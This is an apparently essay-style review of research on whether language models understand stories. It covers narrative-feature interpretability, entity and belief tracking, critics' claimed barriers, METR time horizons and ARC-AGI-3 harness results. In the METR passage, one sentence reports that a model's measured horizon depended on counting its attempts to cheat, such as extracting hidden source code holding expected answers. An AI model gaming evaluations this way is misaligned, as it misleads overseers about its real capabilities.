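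Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill went further in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, not in what the word refers to. This view fits stories, since Janet and Jack don't exist and nobody can point to the paints. Bender and Koller could reply that readers have seen real paints and know real people who want things.

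They had already conceded that some text contains more than form. Computer code, for example, often comes with tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, and a learner that could recognise these tests might learn what the code means. Their argument also doesn't cover models that learn from pictures linked to text or from tasks other than predicting text, and developers now train most leading models in some of these ways too. So even if the argument is sound, it applies to only one way of training, and others are available. The problem it describes is therefore closer to a wrong method than to a hard obstacle.

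### Story features inside models

Searle knew how his room worked because he had invented it. With language models, researchers have to find out. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked inside three small models, GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for components that respond to stories:

1. They had language models rate 13,530 short passages, from fairy tales to legal contracts, for how story-like they were. Each rating was the average of three scores from 1 to 5, for characters, sequence of events and an imaginable world.
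2. They ran the passages through each small model and recorded the activity of its attention heads, its neurons and its "features". A feature is a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, which a separate network has learned to detect.
3. They selected the components whose activity rose with the ratings, using a rank correlation of at least 0.5.
4. They disabled the selected components together, and compared the result with disabling equally many components chosen at random.

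To disable features, they replaced the list of numbers x that represents a word with

x − Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the pattern for feature j and zⱼ is how strongly it is active.

They then tested the components on 394 other passages, which people had rated for how story-like they were. Disabling the selected features made the models worse at predicting text, especially in the most story-like passages. The correlation between this loss in prediction and the ratings was between 0.83 and 0.86 in the three models, compared with almost zero for random features. Disabling the selected neurons had a similar but mostly weaker effect, and disabling the selected attention heads had little or none.

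The features also affected what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally described a rider who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. When the features most closely tied to characters were disabled, it wrote, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience."

The researchers then tested Gemma and Llama on benchmarks. One is a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, and another, CosmosQA, asks about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. As a control, they used OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the change in percentage points:

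| Test | Model | Before | Story features disabled | Random features disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings (English) | Gemma | 82.7 | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| | Llama | 85.0 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| CosmosQA | Gemma | 42.6 | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| | Llama | 81.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | Gemma | 69.4 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| | Llama | 86.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Disabling the story features lowered the models' scores on the story tests without a comparable drop on the science test, which suggests that it did not simply make the models worse at everything. But the models still chose the right ending more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so most of the ability survived.

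The large effect on endings may also exaggerate how much the features contribute to comprehension. In that test, the model has to judge how probable each ending is as text, and disabling the features was already known to make story text harder to predict. In the other two tests, the model only has to pick a letter, so CosmosQA is the fairer comparison with the science questions. On CosmosQA, disabling the story features lowered the score only about two or three points more than disabling random ones.

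Other results were mixed. In Gemma, disabling the features also harmed story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama it had a clear effect only in English. Both models became slightly better at preferring true answers to common misconceptions, which fits a theory that models produce false statements by filling gaps with stories. But a second test of unsupported statements showed no clear effect, and Gemma did worse on a third. Disabling the features tied to a story's world did not lower world-building scores more than other scores.

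Some of the features seem to have little to do with stories. In Gemma, one of the features that tracked the ratings most closely responded to "punctuation and sentence endings", according to an automatic description. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also a circularity in their argument. They used story tests to measure whether a model makes sense of a situation, so they can't conclude from the same tests that it makes sense of situations in general by using story features.

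### Keeping track of who has what

A component that detects stories could be active throughout Charniak's example without representing that Janet wants the paints, so to test whether models represent the situation, researchers look for information about particular people and objects.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how language models handle descriptions in which the contents of boxes change. In an invented example, a book starts in box A, someone moves it to box B, and someone else puts an apple in box A. The models tended to wait until they were asked about a box, then gather the relevant parts of the text and work out its contents. A reader could instead update a mental picture after every sentence.

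This is the opposite of Charniak's plan to draw conclusions while reading. It may also differ from what people do, since those who heard about the turtles on the log seemed to remember a scene. But a language model can use attention to look back at any earlier sentence in its context, so it has less need to keep a running record. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion weights can keep track of entities, and that in naturalistic narratives models do so better than people.

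Characters' beliefs are harder to track, because they can differ from the facts. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave large versions of Llama short stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Bob knows what is in the cup only if he can see Carla. The researchers found that the model linked each person, container and drink by their order in the story. If the story stated that Bob could see Carla, the model used this to look up what she had done and add it to what Bob believed. When the researchers copied the relevant internal activity of the model from one story to another, its answers changed as they had predicted.

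This is good evidence that a model can represent a belief separately from the facts, at least in short stories that follow one template. It doesn't show that a model uses the same method for the story about Janet, which never states what she is trying to make Jack believe.

### Three questions in one word

People who argue about whether a program understands a story may be asking any of these questions:

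- Does it answer questions about new stories reliably?
- Does it represent the situation in the story, such as who wants what?
- Is it conscious of what the story means?

The answers to these three questions can differ. SAM represented the customer and the fish in a form that its programmers could read, but it couldn't handle most stories. Language models answer far more questions, although researchers have found only fragments of how they represent what is happening. Searle's room answers perfectly, and its rules might represent the hamburger, but Searle insists that neither he nor the room as a whole understands the Chinese story. Benchmarks test whether a system answers correctly, and studies of a model's internal activity examine whether it represents the story's events. Neither can settle whether it consciously understands the story without a theory of consciousness, which people also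 disagree about.

The debate about the stall was mainly about the first question. Minsky complained that no program could do what a typical five-year-old can, and Charniak gave up on demons because they missed an inference that any reader would make. Even Dreyfus, who thought that programs lacked bodies and human concerns, expected this to limit what they could do. The second question mattered as a possible explanation for the failures, because researchers such as Charniak and Lenat thought a program would need the right representation to give the right answers. Almost no one attributed the failures to a lack of consciousness.

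Schank and Searle were partly arguing about different questions, because they meant different things by "understand". In 1978, Schank explained that he meant the program SAM could build a chain of causes and effects representing what happened in a story. Searle used the word in its ordinary sense and replied that the program's understanding was zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2015 Schank was using the word more as Searle did, and held that no computer could "understand when you tell it something".

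## What still fails, and whether it marks an obstacle

The best-known critics of language models make a weaker claim than Schank did. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton all think that machines could become generally intelligent, but not by learning to predict text. Between them, they say that language models lack four abilities that people have: learning from few examples, continuing to learn after training, staying reliable over long tasks, and coping with unfamiliar situations.

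### Learning from few examples

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, often remarks that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. He thinks language models can't learn this efficiently because text says too little about the physical world. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's optic nerves have carried about two million bytes a second:

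16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that machines should learn mainly from video. But his figures also imply that children learn from a great deal of data, even though they hear relatively few words. Blind children receive far less data yet grow up with common sense, so the quantity of data can't be what matters most.

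Language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the text they are reading. François Chollet, a computer scientist, designed the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019 to test something similar. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose paper on a later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. Language models did badly however large they grew, until developers had them reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

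A change of method seems to have removed this mismatch, but the foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. A model may need only three examples in the test because it has already been trained on so many others.

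### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so nothing that happens in a conversation changes them. Sutton considers this a basic flaw. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence means learning from experience how to achieve goals in the world.
2. A language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen if it acts.
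3. Predicting the next word is not a goal about the world, so nothing tells the model whether what it said was right.
4. So it can't learn from its own experience as it works, and systems that can will eventually overtake it.

Patel replied that imitating people could give a system a good start, and that training with rewards could then supply the goals. DeepSeek's model had already learned this way. This weakens the third step, but only for training, because a model that has spent a week on a company's accounts still begins its next job with the same weights it had before.

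A network that simply continues training can lose what it learned earlier. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding one, then sums that involved adding two. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set. Networks can also become worse at learning anything new. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of picture-sorting tasks, one after another. It got 89 per cent of the pictures right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th. They largely prevented the decline by repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units.

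That result suggests that the usual training method is at fault, though the networks were far smaller than language models and did not have to remember the earlier tasks. Developers currently avoid the problem by adding saved notes and summaries to the text the model reads. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills such as playing the violin, which people can't master by rereading notes from earlier lessons.

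### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has also argued that a language model's errors must accumulate. Suppose each piece of text it writes has probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The probability that n pieces are all right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each piece of a model's answer has an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right is 37 per cent for 1,000 pieces and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 pieces. This calculation assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, but models that write out their reasoning often correct them.

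The best-known measurements come from the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their times show how long each task is. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve for a task that takes an expert time t is

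P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, h, the length of task it could complete half the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes. But the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the length it could complete four times in five was only 25 minutes. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, so the ratio between the two lengths rose from about five to nearly fourteen. The Opus figures are only approximate, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

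The gap matters because many jobs require far better than 80 per cent reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a task length of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures because they would depend on many very short tasks and on small choices of method. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

These measurements also count against LeCun's explanation. If random slips happened at a constant rate, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon would be about 44 minutes instead of 25. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. This suggests that what the task required mattered more than accumulated slips.

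In May 2026, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. A month later, METR (2026) reported that the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers counted attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. When models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff judged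 none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He found that the 80 per cent horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Even so, the Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI figures showing that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code to run them. Staff may have changed which tasks they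 gave the agents, so it is hard to attribute either the progress or the shortfall to the models alone.

### Coping with the unfamiliar

Marcus has made much the same objection to neural networks since the 1990s. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers. Every training example was even, so its last digit was zero. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it produced 1110. A person would see that the rule was to copy every digit, but this network learned each digit separately, and no training example had a one in the last place.

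Marcus concluded that networks need some way to apply a rule to any value, as symbolic programs do. His example supports this, but a network that used the same weights for every digit would also have copied 1111, so the failure came from the design of the network in his example.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Roitblat (2025) argues that people do most of the work for which models get credit. People choose the problem, the training data, the network design and the measure of success, and the computer only adjusts numbers. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He says such systems succeed at well-structured problems, which have a clear goal, a definite set of moves and a way to check the answer. Most everyday problems lack this structure, and working out how to look at them is often the hardest part.

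One of Roitblat's examples is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to work out whether 31 dominoes can cover them. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but the colours of the squares show that it is impossible. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while every domino covers one square of each colour. Roitblat says that models can repeat this solution because people have published it, but could not find such an insight themselves.

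This is now doubtful. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old mathematical problem. But people chose the problem, and mathematics has strict standards for what counts as a solution. METR's result about designing tests fits Roitblat's argument better, since nobody had told the models what would make a test useful. iXBT reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people.

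His list of human contributions is weaker evidence than he suggests. Evolution, parents and teachers also supply much of the structure of a person's thinking, and nobody concludes from this that the person only adjusts connections between nerve cells. The important question is whether the system can structure a new problem after people have finished building it.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this in a limited way. It consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The player has to:

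1. try actions and watch what changes;
2. work out the rules;
3. infer what counts as winning;
4. plan a series of moves, and revise the plan if something unexpected happens.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from text gives little direct help. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

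The score depends on efficiency. If a fairly good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, h / a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

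The foundation says that people can solve all of the games. More precisely, ten people tried each one, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. So a score well below 100 per cent could still be ordinary for a person, but the first scores for language models were close to zero:

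| Month in 2026 | Best model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from a revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores reported at the launch, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent. All the scores in the table are for games the foundation keeps private.

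ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took notes in a compact code of its own as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for the maze game, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. This behavior is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's earlier claim that current models can't switch to an approach unless someone has designed it into them.

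### The model or its set-up

On the day ARC Prize reported the 62.7 per cent score, it also reported that Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. The difference was the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its replies. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which kept the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories into summaries.

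On one reading, the low scores were mainly due to the test's set-up, as OpenAI had argued in July after studying GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Human testers could remember their reasoning from a moment earlier, so it is hardly fair to compare them with a model that could not.

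On the other reading, the set-up accounts for part of the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness with maximum effort. The standard harness let Astra write down whatever it needed, and ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way.

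According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The foundation had seen Opus 4.6 score 97.1 per cent on one game with a specialised harness built by researchers at Duke University, but zero on another game with or without the harness. OpenAI's settings contained no strategies for the games and worked on nearly all of them. Whether an AI is general depends on what the system can do, so there is no reason to exclude a general-purpose memory just because it lies outside the network.

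The 99.9 per cent result therefore suggests that much of the remaining failure came from a mismatch between the model and the way the harness handled its memory. But memory can't explain the whole rise since March, because scores in the foundation's own set-up also rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent, mostly because of new models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues instead that perception, rather than planning, governs results on the test. The foundation had rejected a similar explanation because Opus 4.6 could play one of the games almost perfectly from the same grids once it had a suitable strategy.

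It is less clear whether the new ability extends beyond such games. Opus 5's developers already knew the format of ARC-AGI-3, and the model improved much less on a private test of other puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the model before it. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes an open-ended test in Minecraft, in which Astra got further than any earlier system. Then an explosion destroyed its equipment, and it did little but grow potatoes for several hours. One run is only anecdotal evidence, but short games with fixed rules don't test whether a system can recover from such a setback.

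### How quickly such barriers have fallen

People who doubt that these barriers will last can point to the many that have already fallen. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions. The winning entry in a 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, scored 24 per cent. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent using far more computing power. That month Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called a score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and said that on the current trend models would master the test by the end of the year. Astra mastered it within eight weeks when run with OpenAI's settings.

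This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "never". It is weaker evidence about the barriers themselves, because a company can train for a benchmark once it is published. Roitblat adds that a test score doesn't show how a system succeeded, since a method that works only for that test would get the same score. He is right, but critics who use this reply should say what result would change their minds, because otherwise no success could count as evidence against the barrier.

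### What "another method is needed" concedes

The critics could make their claims testable by saying what would distinguish an obstacle from a mismatch:

| Claimed barrier | Evidence of an obstacle | Evidence of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Very different methods all need far more data than a child gets | A new method learns as much as a child from similar data |
| Learning after training | Every system that keeps learning loses old skills or the ability to acquire new ones | A change in training, such as resetting little-used units, also works in large models |
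| Long tasks | Reliability stops improving at about the same length of task, whatever the design | New training or better memory makes success reliable on much longer tasks |
| Unfamiliar situations | Systems with different designs fail on the same new problems | A general change of design or set-up removes the failures without information about the test |

People manage all four to some degree, so a machine could too, unless brains do something no machine can. LeCun, Marcus, Sutton and Roitblat accept this when they say another method is needed. Roitblat writes that general intelligence may be achievable, but only with inventions that are hard to predict. Only arguments like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which was meant to cover every method of machine learning, would rule out more than the current approach.

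But a hard obstacle can also be a difficulty that every method has to overcome, and the critics have not conceded that no such difficulties exist. For example, any system that keeps learning has to change without losing what it already knows. Replacing language models would not remove that requirement, though a better method might meet it easily.

It is also easy to claim a mismatch without naming a better method, but LeCun has named one. He wants networks to learn from video by predicting a simplified description of what will happen next instead of every pixel, then plan with those predictions. In 2025, his colleagues at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is some evidence that his method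 suits physical tasks, but the robots only moved objects around a table, and the system needed far more video than any child could watch.
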